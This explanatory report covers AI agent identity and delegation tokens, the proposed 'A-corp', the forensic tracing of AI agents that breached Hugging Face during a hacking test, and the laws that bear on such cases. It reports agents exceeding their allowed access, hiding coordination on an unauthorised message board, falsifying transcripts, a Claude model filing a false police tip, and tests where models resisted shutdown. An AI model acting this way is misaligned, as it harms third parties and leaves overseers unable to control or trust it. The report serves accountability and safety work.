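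A service made up of several programs can do something similar internally with a transaction token, which covers one transaction with fixed details. Someone who stole a token for a €400 payment couldn't use it to pay €4,000.

To reconstruct the chain, an investigator needs records from every server along the way. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) notes that existing logs often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task or what the user intended. The customs firm's log might show only that the fourteenth agent called, with no mention of the furniture importer.

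### Signed web requests

The booking system also has to check that the agent presenting a token is the one that received it. Two programs can verify each other when they open an encrypted connection. But many websites end that connection at a gateway, which opens another one to the server behind it, so the server can verify only the gateway.

An agent can use its private key to sign the important parts of a web request, such as the action, the address and a hash of the contents. The signature travels with the request, so the server can check it with the matching public key even after the request has passed through several gateways. The signature protects only the parts it covers, so the rules that Kasselman and colleagues describe require the agent to sign the action as well as the address. An attacker could record a signed request and send it again. Services can guard against this by accepting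 each request only once and only for a short time.

### Standards work in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents, which it outlines in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In February, NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify agents, limit and audit what they do, and make it hard for anyone to deny an action later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses.

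The IETF has gone further, though it has no finished standard for agent identity either. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an internet draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates it. WIMSE, an IETF working group on identity for software, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which could still change a lot.

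Other drafts are individual proposals with no such backing. Two of them disagree about whether an agent needs a human owner. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry modelled on the one for internet domain names, but with human operators optional. The registry would tie its most trusted identities to physical security chips, with one identity per chip, so a fraudster who wanted a thousand such identities would have to buy a thousand chips. This would suit Tolland badly, because its twenty agents share four rented servers. Agents without a chip would start in the lowest tier and have to build up a reputation.

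*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes that services refuse any request that doesn't identify both the agent and its owner. Each record of an agent's actions would also contain a hash of the previous record, so deleting one from the middle would leave a visible break. Deleting the latest records would leave no break, so someone else would need to keep a copy. The owner requirement is more useful for attribution than the hash chain, because a victim has nobody to sue if an agent has a permanent identity but no identified owner.

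### Seventeen copies and a mystery Claude

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A phone app offers to speed up a family's slow internet connection, and the owner taps "Yes". The app's agent, Claude 6.1-Agent, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, while others consult a service based on GPT-7. A group of small Qwen agents surveys the nearby access points, and the family's Alexa coordinates with them all. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that it can improve the connection by 60%.

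Three months later, two FBI agents arrive. The home network has been connecting through other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The owner asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service, and that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the proposed routes. The Qwen agents had shut down months earlier, MeshBoost denies responsibility, and no one acknowledges running the agent that approved the route.

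Knowing the weights would help very little here. The original Claude and its seventeen copies presumably share the same weights, and the mystery Claude might share them too, whether it worked for the family, for MeshBoost or for a stranger using a false name. Thin identity, the link from an AI's action to a human principal, would establish whom the mystery Claude worked for, but not whether the eighteen Claudes were one agent or eighteen, or whether the GPT-7 service was part of the same agent because it worked towards the same goal.

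Arbel and colleagues use the term "thick" identity to mean dividing AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They think this will become necessary because a human principal may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to predict what an agent will do. The law punishes an employee who commits a crime that the employer couldn't have foreseen, and Arbel and colleagues want a similar option for AI agents.

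A penalty aimed at the wrong agent wouldn't deter anyone. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both to deter either.

Experiments can partly answer whether copies of a model behave like the first pair of twins or the second. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, though the models may just have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

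### Companies run by AI agents

Their proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities. When the company is founded, an AI manager would receive the company's private key, and a public registry would list the matching public key.

The manager can use the key to issue narrower tokens to other agents. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might get a token for reading the network settings, another for researching paid services without buying anything, and a third for spending up to $100. The Qwen agents' tokens could let them look at nearby routers and take notes. An investigator could then trace the token used for any action back through each delegation to the A-corp and its owner, without having to decide how many agents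 there were.

But tokens leave a trail only where somebody checks them. A bank would check a token before making a payment. The neighbours' routers let the agents in without checking for one, so the defence contractor's records would still not show who had sent them. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that market pressure can't protect strangers who never chose to deal with an agent. They think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials. Even that might not have helped the contractor unless routers also had to check.

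The property an A-corp owns is supposed to produce thick identity. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, including computing power to run. A manager that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose those resources if that agent spends them on its own projects or incurs damages for misconduct. So a Claude that wants to book a flight to Istanbul might let a Claude that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but wouldn't let it spend freely. A-corps whose managers delegate badly would run out of money, and those that survive should act like single agents with consistent goals.

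This reasoning is plausible but mostly theoretical. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but the simulation is much simpler than an economy of competing A-corps. Competition also rewards companies that keep their money, and those will be the law-abiding ones only if courts catch enough of the companies that break the law.

The liability rule, at least, is clear. Anything an agent does with an A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act. If Tolland's fourteenth agent had worked for an A-corp, the A-corp probably couldn't have avoided liability by blaming the stranger's email. That would help the people who lost their bookings and give managers a strong reason to limit permissions.

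### Objections to A-corps

Arbel and colleagues say their argument needs only systems that behave as if they pursue goals, whether or not those systems have feelings. This is their reply to the objection that AI systems don't want anything and so can't respond to penalties.

A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to do serious harm, and an A-corp would help it collect them. They answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts could watch and confiscate an A-corp's property more easily than hidden assets. Other A-corps would also have reason to stop one that threatened the legal order they profit from. These answers are reasonable if courts can still control the AI, but they offer little protection once it has grown too powerful.

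A-corps might also end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People would also keep the right to vote for tighter rules.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki earlier argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful to criminals. Arbel and colleagues think their design avoids this problem by making ownership public. Hadfield and colleagues raise different doubts, pointing out that existing law on negligence, property and companies can already hold people accountable for what agents do, and that people might use a new legal person to escape liability.

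Under limited liability, if an A-corp with $5,000 in assets causes $2 million of damage, its owner would normally lose only the $5,000. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can make owners pay when a company has too little capital or hides a fraud, and they are willing to abandon limited liability if it works badly. But the victim would still have to convince a court to make the owner pay.

The tokens and the public registry provide most of the tracing in their proposal, and a government could require both without creating a new kind of company. The case for A-corps therefore depends on whether penalising AI agents directly would work, which nobody yet knows. Lawmakers may allow such companies before anyone finds out. Hadfield and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Argentina's Congress was considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create companies of this kind, and that Delaware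 had introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" the month before.

### What an ID proves

A valid credential proves only that the sender of a request could use a particular key. Tolland's agents could share one key, or a thief could steal it. If someone copied the fourteenth agent together with its memory and its key, both copies would pass every check. Keeping the key in a security chip makes it much harder to copy, and a short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works. Neither measure helps if the owner lends the agent to someone else, or if a stranger takes control of it through a hidden instruction.

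Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. In the fourteenth agent's case, the credential would have correctly identified the agent and the importer, but an investigator would still have needed the agent's message history to find the stranger's email and clear the importer's clerk.

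An ID also doesn't show which weights an agent is using. Tolland could replace release 3 with a cheaper model and keep using the same credentials. One remedy is to issue each credential only after receiving a remote attestation report that contains the right root hash. Kasselman and colleagues' draft allows this check but doesn't require it. The credentials expire quickly, so the check would happen often. The report would have to cover the server that runs the model, which may not be the machine that runs the agent's program.

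### Privacy, anonymity and small developers

An ID that helps an investigator can also help someone track an innocent user. If a personal assistant shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a bank and a political website, they can combine their records on its user, much as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies will keep adding information to IDs, that hackers or governments will obtain the databases linking IDs to users, and that services will use the information to turn some people away unfairly.

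Hadfield and colleagues describe a design that would keep names out of ordinary transactions. The design came from a workshop they held in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators.

1. The person or company responsible for an agent registers it with an independent registry.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier, which works like a car's number plate.
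3. A shop or bank can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for more details when the stakes are higher, such as which models the agent uses and what it may do.
4. If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose who is responsible after a proper legal process.

Arbel and colleagues make a similar comparison with credit cards, where a shop checks that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is.

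The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity standards normally means that each service receives a different identifier for the same agent. That would stop the pharmacy and the bank from matching their records. It would also keep the operators of two websites from noticing that the same faulty agent was disrupting both, which was one of Chan and colleagues' reasons for having IDs. The registry could still link the identifiers, but it would then hold the kind of database that Chan and colleagues fear someone might steal or misuse.

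People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue IDs for those agents. If services required IDs, these people could lose access or have to use a large provider. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get the certificates that HTTPS needs. That would solve the technical problem cheaply, though a certificate that anyone can get automatically may not show who is responsible for the agent.

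A-corps would cost more, since their owners would have to register and fund each one. Arbel and colleagues see these requirements as useful because they discourage people from creating a new company for every agent. The requirements could also deter a student or a two-person firm. Arbel and colleagues also suggest making businesses jointly liable if they deal with an agent without checking its credentials. A cautious business might respond by accepting agents only from a few well-known providers.

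Both groups would let the rules vary with the risk. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version covering only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more when an agent wants to open a bank account, rent AI chips or make biological materials. This seems much better than a universal requirement. A student's agent that only reads public web pages could stay anonymous, and the student would need to register it only before letting it spend money or phone strangers.

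## Attributing a harmful action after the event

AI agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Nobody worked out whose agents they were until 20 July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared evidence from what had looked like two separate incidents. OpenAI had been testing the agents and hadn't known that they had attacked anyone.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its own logs

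Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't identify the model behind them or tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. This uncertainty made attribution harder, because only a hosted model was certain to have a provider with account records.

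Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log. Within hours, the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

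The log was much less useful for finding the operator, because the agents had used other people's accounts and machines. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services, besides public tools such as text-sharing sites. The agents launched the main attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Anyone who traced the traffic would first have reached that customer, who was also a victim.

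### How the two investigations met

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the model unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
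| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two cases |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The alert on 19 July concerned internal accounts at OpenAI, and at first nothing tied it to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of models' hacking abilities, and began stopping the test runs that afternoon. They also preserved files from a third-party storage account that the agents had used as a staging area. The files included credentials for Hugging Face.

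OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about replacing those credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this answer as the moment OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had found two more matches: the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to agents.

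All three links came from the systems the agents had used, not from the model itself. They also didn't rule out a human attacker. The agents had collected some credentials that anyone could have found on the public internet, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the two matching ones were among them. The hostname identified a server, not who was using it. If a human intruder had taken over the server and attacked Hugging Face through it, all three links could have looked the same. OpenAI could check for this in its transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent reasoned and did.

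The discovery was also partly luck. According to OpenAI, the agents set off the alert when they went on to attack OpenAI's own network, and that attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and the search could have lasted much longer.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to put together evidence held by different people at the company. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the package server as an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the same kind of activity, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July another team investigated an outage and found that agents had taken control of the server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders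 of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

### From the company to the agent

Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it could use its records to work out what each model had done. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, did some of the rest. For example, one of them copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face's first disclosure had described a single attacker.

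Distinguishing the individual agents was harder. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigate for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

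The agents had picked their own names. The researchers first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents used it, with different endings.

Logins were little help because OpenAI had given many research workloads (separate computing jobs) the same credential for the package server. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage, but on 8 July the agents set up a new message board through a part of the server that required no login.

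The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, and that its data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report and didn't check its claims. An investigator would benefit from comparing transcripts with records that the agents couldn't access, such as the victim's own logs.

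### Finding every copy

OpenAI also had to find and stop every running copy. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had still been running.

The day before, OpenAI had told the public that the research model was deactivated and encrypted. That may have been accurate, since the leftover checkpoint might not have counted as the same model. Even so, this should have been an easy case, because OpenAI had kept the weights private and ran them on machines it controlled. It still took nine days after connecting the two incidents to stop the last copy it has reported.

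OpenAI describes the leftover checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may explain the delay. A copy that answers few requests leaves few log entries, so a search for busy workloads can easily miss it. Training also produces many checkpoints, and checking against a list of known hashes finds only those whose hashes somebody has added to the list.

Stopping one model might not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain control of the package server. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere. It is also building tools that can find and halt tests by workload, type of agent or task.

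### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

Anthropic started with its own transcripts and traced incidents from there to the people affected. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had found them. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August, while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

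The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A developer can have the transcript of an intrusion by its own model and still miss the intrusion for seven months if nobody knows to read it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency but didn't name any of them publicly, partly at their request.

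Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

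Detection probably accounted for most of the delay. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. The police had a copy all along but had no reason to connect it with an AI company.

### Which techniques would have shortened the search

None of the published investigations covers how signatures, fingerprints, attestation or agent IDs would have performed in the Hugging Face case, so the answers below are inferences from the published facts.

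| Technique | Finding the operator | Finding OpenAI's remaining copies |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and provenance statements | No help, because Hugging Face had no model file | Useful if they linked every checkpoint to its parent |
| Fingerprints | At most a hint about the model's family | Useful for unlabelled checkpoints |
| Recomputing outputs | No help without a reference copy | Little help |
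| Remote attestation | No help, because the agents never had to show a report | Useful if machines needed attestation to get a decryption key |
| Agent IDs | Useful only if they stayed attached to requests | Useful if each ID recorded the exact checkpoint |
| Sharing evidence between companies | Probably days faster | No help |

Hugging Face would have struggled to fingerprint the unknown model because it had no weights to measure and no service to query, only the commands the agents had chosen to send. Outsiders also had no reference copy of the unreleased model. A good guess that the agents ran on an OpenAI model would still have given Hugging Face a reason to call OpenAI. But many OpenAI customers use such models, so the company might well have searched its customers' accounts before checking its own tests.

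Hugging Face could have traced the agents to OpenAI on the first day if their requests had arrived with an agent ID. But the agents were using other people's credentials and machines, so an ID attached inside OpenAI's network could have been lost before the requests reached Hugging Face. To ensure that requests carried an ID, Hugging Face would have had to reject those without one. Inside OpenAI, a separate credential for each agent would have been more useful because it would have made the package server's logs much easier to read.

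Simply exchanging evidence would probably have saved the most time. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July. If Hugging Face had mentioned the storage account or the hostname then, OpenAI could have recognised its own server and started searching three days sooner. This assumes that Hugging Face had noticed them by then, which the published accounts don't establish. A company may not want to publish such details while an attacker could read them, but it could share them privately with the main AI developers.

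Better monitoring might have made the search unnecessary. The monitors OpenAI had at the time weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the system would have done, because OpenAI improved it using lessons from this incident.

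### If the operator had wanted to hide

OpenAI was looking for the source of the problem and reported what it found. A criminal group running an open-weight model on rented servers would not have called Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, and it would have avoided any server whose name identified the group. Hugging Face would have had only the storage account and the Modal customer's application to work from.

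The storage account and the application would both have led to other victims first, because the account belonged to a user whose credential had leaked and the application didn't require a login. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which could have demanded connection records from both companies and traced the connections back one step at a time. A missing log at any step could have ended the trail, and identifying the open-weight model wouldn't have restored it.

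A criminal using a hosted model would have been easier to find, because the provider could have searched its customers' conversations for the commands in Hugging Face's log. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) gives its own labels to the actors it catches abusing its models. A label can tie several attacks to one actor, but an actor who signed up with a false name and a stolen card could still be anonymous.

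OpenAI could also have tried to hide its role. Hugging Face had the hostname and would probably have asked about it. OpenAI could have replied that an intruder had hijacked the server, which would have fitted everything Hugging Face could see. Only OpenAI had the transcripts, which would have contradicted that story.

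## What an accountability regime would need, and what the law provides

OpenAI disclosed publicly that it had traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. An accountability regime also has to work for companies that would rather not disclose such an attack. Developers would need to know where copies of their models are and to report any theft or loss of control. Someone would have to be accountable for each derivative model, cloud firms would have to know who their customers are, and agents would need IDs for consequential actions. A government would need the power to order a shutdown, and an independent party would have to verify it.

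The EU and three American states have some of this in law. The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds detail for the models that pose the greatest risks, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

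Most duties in California and New York fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. The operations threshold measures computing rather than ability, so a developer that learns to train strong models with less computing can fall below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting in 2027.

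As of early December 2026, there were only bills at the federal level. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government order a shutdown. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two others. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

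### Knowing where the copies are

Companies that sign the EU code promise to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. They also promise to set up alerts for when somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, and to use attested trusted execution environments "as appropriate" while the weights are in use. The American state laws have no equivalent to the register.

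The register covers stored files, so it wouldn't necessarily show how many running copies have been loaded from a file, let alone which agents use them. It also stays inside the company. Under the European Commission's code, the security duties end once a developer publishes the weights, and they never apply to a model weaker than one anyone can download.

A register like this might have shortened OpenAI's search for the checkpoint it found still running nine days after the two companies connected their cases. But training jobs save checkpoints automatically, so the register would have to update automatically too. A register that engineers filled in by hand would probably have left out that checkpoint.

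SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its approach to securing unreleased weights, which a developer could do without counting its copies. New York goes a little further by barring large developers from operating a frontier model there unless they file a disclosure statement with the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration had opened by November. The register will list companies rather than models, though police could at least use it to find someone to contact.

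### Reporting a theft or a loss of control

The rules differ most on stolen weights.

| Rule | When a company must report stolen weights | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Whenever its model is involved in a serious security breach, which includes theft of the weights | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| SB 53 | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery |
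| RAISE Act | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |

Both states cut the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has the same deadlines as New York, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats (*Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

The injury condition leaves a serious gap. If a spy copied a Californian developer's best model, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell the state until someone was hurt as a result. The state could easily never find out, or find out only when copies could be anywhere. American securities rules might force a listed company to tell its investors, but only if the theft was material to them.

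The Hugging Face case also fits the state definitions poorly. The harm to Hugging Face would not have been enough, since nobody died and the known damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The case might still fall under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which might meet that description.

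The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cyberattack involving their models within five days. OpenAI made its announcement one day after it connected the two incidents, faster than any of these rules would have required. The delay came before OpenAI knew, and a deadline that starts when the company finds out can't shorten it.

The two states' reporting forms must cover the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Those four items would seldom let anyone match a report to a victim's logs. The EU code calls for the first report to identify the model and describe the chain of events, and for the final report to analyze the cause, including the inputs. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

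California and New York exempt the reports from public-records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. That protects trade secrets, but it means a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't search for a developer that reported trouble in the same week. Members of the public can also file reports, so a state office could receive reports from both the company and the developer and match them. Neither law requires the office to look for such matches. The offices must review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public.

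New York could improve on this without a new statute. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (New York State Legislature, 2026) lets the state's AI office add reporting requirements by rule, including for information gathered after an incident. The office could ask for file hashes, server names and the addresses of outside accounts. It is unclear whether it has enough staff to use them. In September, Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

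Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions a separate federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents.

### Who answers for a derivative

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third as much computing as the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

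Tolland would be nowhere near the line. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token. Suppose the parent has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, while Tolland fine-tuned it on 100 million:

parent: 6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 1.5×10¹³ = 6.3×10²⁴ operations

fine-tuning: 6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 10⁸ = 4.2×10¹⁹ operations

A third of the parent's total is 2.1×10²⁴, so Tolland would have to do 50,000 times as much training to count as a provider. It might still have duties for the booking service it built around the model.

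The test is clear and spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork. But it measures the effort that goes into modifying a model, and a short fine-tuning run can remove the model's safeguards. Someone who did that would usually have no obligations as a model provider, while the original developer could fairly say that it had released a different model.

The EU code's documentation form has two fields that would help an investigator. One is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash, if the provider has it. The other is for the names and versions of any models it was derived from. Companies below the one-third threshold don't have to fill in the form, and most derivatives presumably fall below that threshold.

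American state law leaves out modifiers in a different way. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. The count includes fine-tuning, but a small firm that adapts a large model hasn't itself used that many. The original developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, but it's unclear whether a version that someone else has modified still counts as one of them.

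None of this determines who pays damages. The RAISE Act doesn't let victims sue under it, and it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Ordinary negligence law still applies. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but a court would still have to decide whose model a derivative counts as.

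The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, comes closer to an answer. It treats software as a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. But it compensates only natural persons, so it would not cover a business that lost its bookings to Tolland's agent. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

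One possible rule would make the publisher of a derivative model responsible for all its defects unless the publisher can show that the defects came from a named parent model. Publishers would then have a reason to sign their models and record their ancestry, whereas now they can gain by doing neither. The rule would work only on publishers who can be found.

### Who is renting the machines

A cloud firm's billing records might lead to Tolland within an hour, but only if the firm knows who its customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule. The proposal wouldn't have covered American customers, so a foreign group might have avoided verification by using an American shell company.

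Export law has a similar history. A rule from January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except models whose weights anyone could download. The licences would have created a useful record of where authorised copies went, but not stolen ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Older controls still restrict support for weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence.

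Proposed customer checks mostly target large training runs, but running a model takes much less hardware. If a stolen model fits on eight GPUs, a check that applies only to customers renting a thousand or more would miss it. Lowering the threshold to eight would cover an enormous number of ordinary customers. The sensible compromise is probably a light identity check for everyone who rents AI chips and closer questions for those who rent many. Resellers would have to follow the same rule, or customers could avoid it by renting through them.

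### IDs for acts that matter

Neither the EU code nor the California and New York laws require an agent to carry an identifier. The AI Act does require companies to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, which helps a person on the phone but doesn't reveal which agent is calling or for whom.

Legislators would have trouble requiring IDs today because the technical standards are unfinished. Once those exist, the law could put the duty on the businesses agents need, such as banks, telephone companies and firms that rent out chips, rather than on the agents themselves. These businesses are much easier to find than agents, and many already have to identify human customers.

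### The power to order a shutdown

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it if it refuses. The laws above give none of the three American states this power, although Spangler reports that New York's governor has said the state could require a "kill switch".

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal one. It would cover companies running a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if they offer it to others as a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

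1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a qualifying incident has occurred. Examples are a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage.
2. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, which could be anything from suspending one account to shutting the system down.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and the system's logs, warns users and confirms that it has finished.
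4. The department checks by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Violating the emergency rules could cost up to $20 million a day.

Preserving the weights and logs would be very useful for attribution, because an investigator could examine the exact model that caused the harm. The third step is the weak point, because a company can truthfully confirm that it has stopped every copy it knows about and still have missed some. OpenAI presumably believed it had stopped every copy when it told the public that its research model was deactivated. An inspector with no independent list of copies would have little to check such a confirmation against.

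The bill also applies poorly to last summer's case. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could reply that a test is no longer controlled once it reaches a third party's servers. The unreleased model that did most of the damage might still fall outside the bill, since OpenAI wasn't offering it to anyone. The drafters can't have had the case in mind, because the text is dated 13 July 2026, a week before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the bill ten days after that date.

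For open-weight models, the power would stop at the company's own service.

### Who checks the developer

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and companies will have to publish them with redactions. California and New York only make developers describe how they use outside assessors.

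The EU code requires outside evaluators to test a model's risks unless the model is similar to others already judged safe enough, or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A public call lasting 20 business days can count as looking. The code requires outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, which leaves that judgment to the company.

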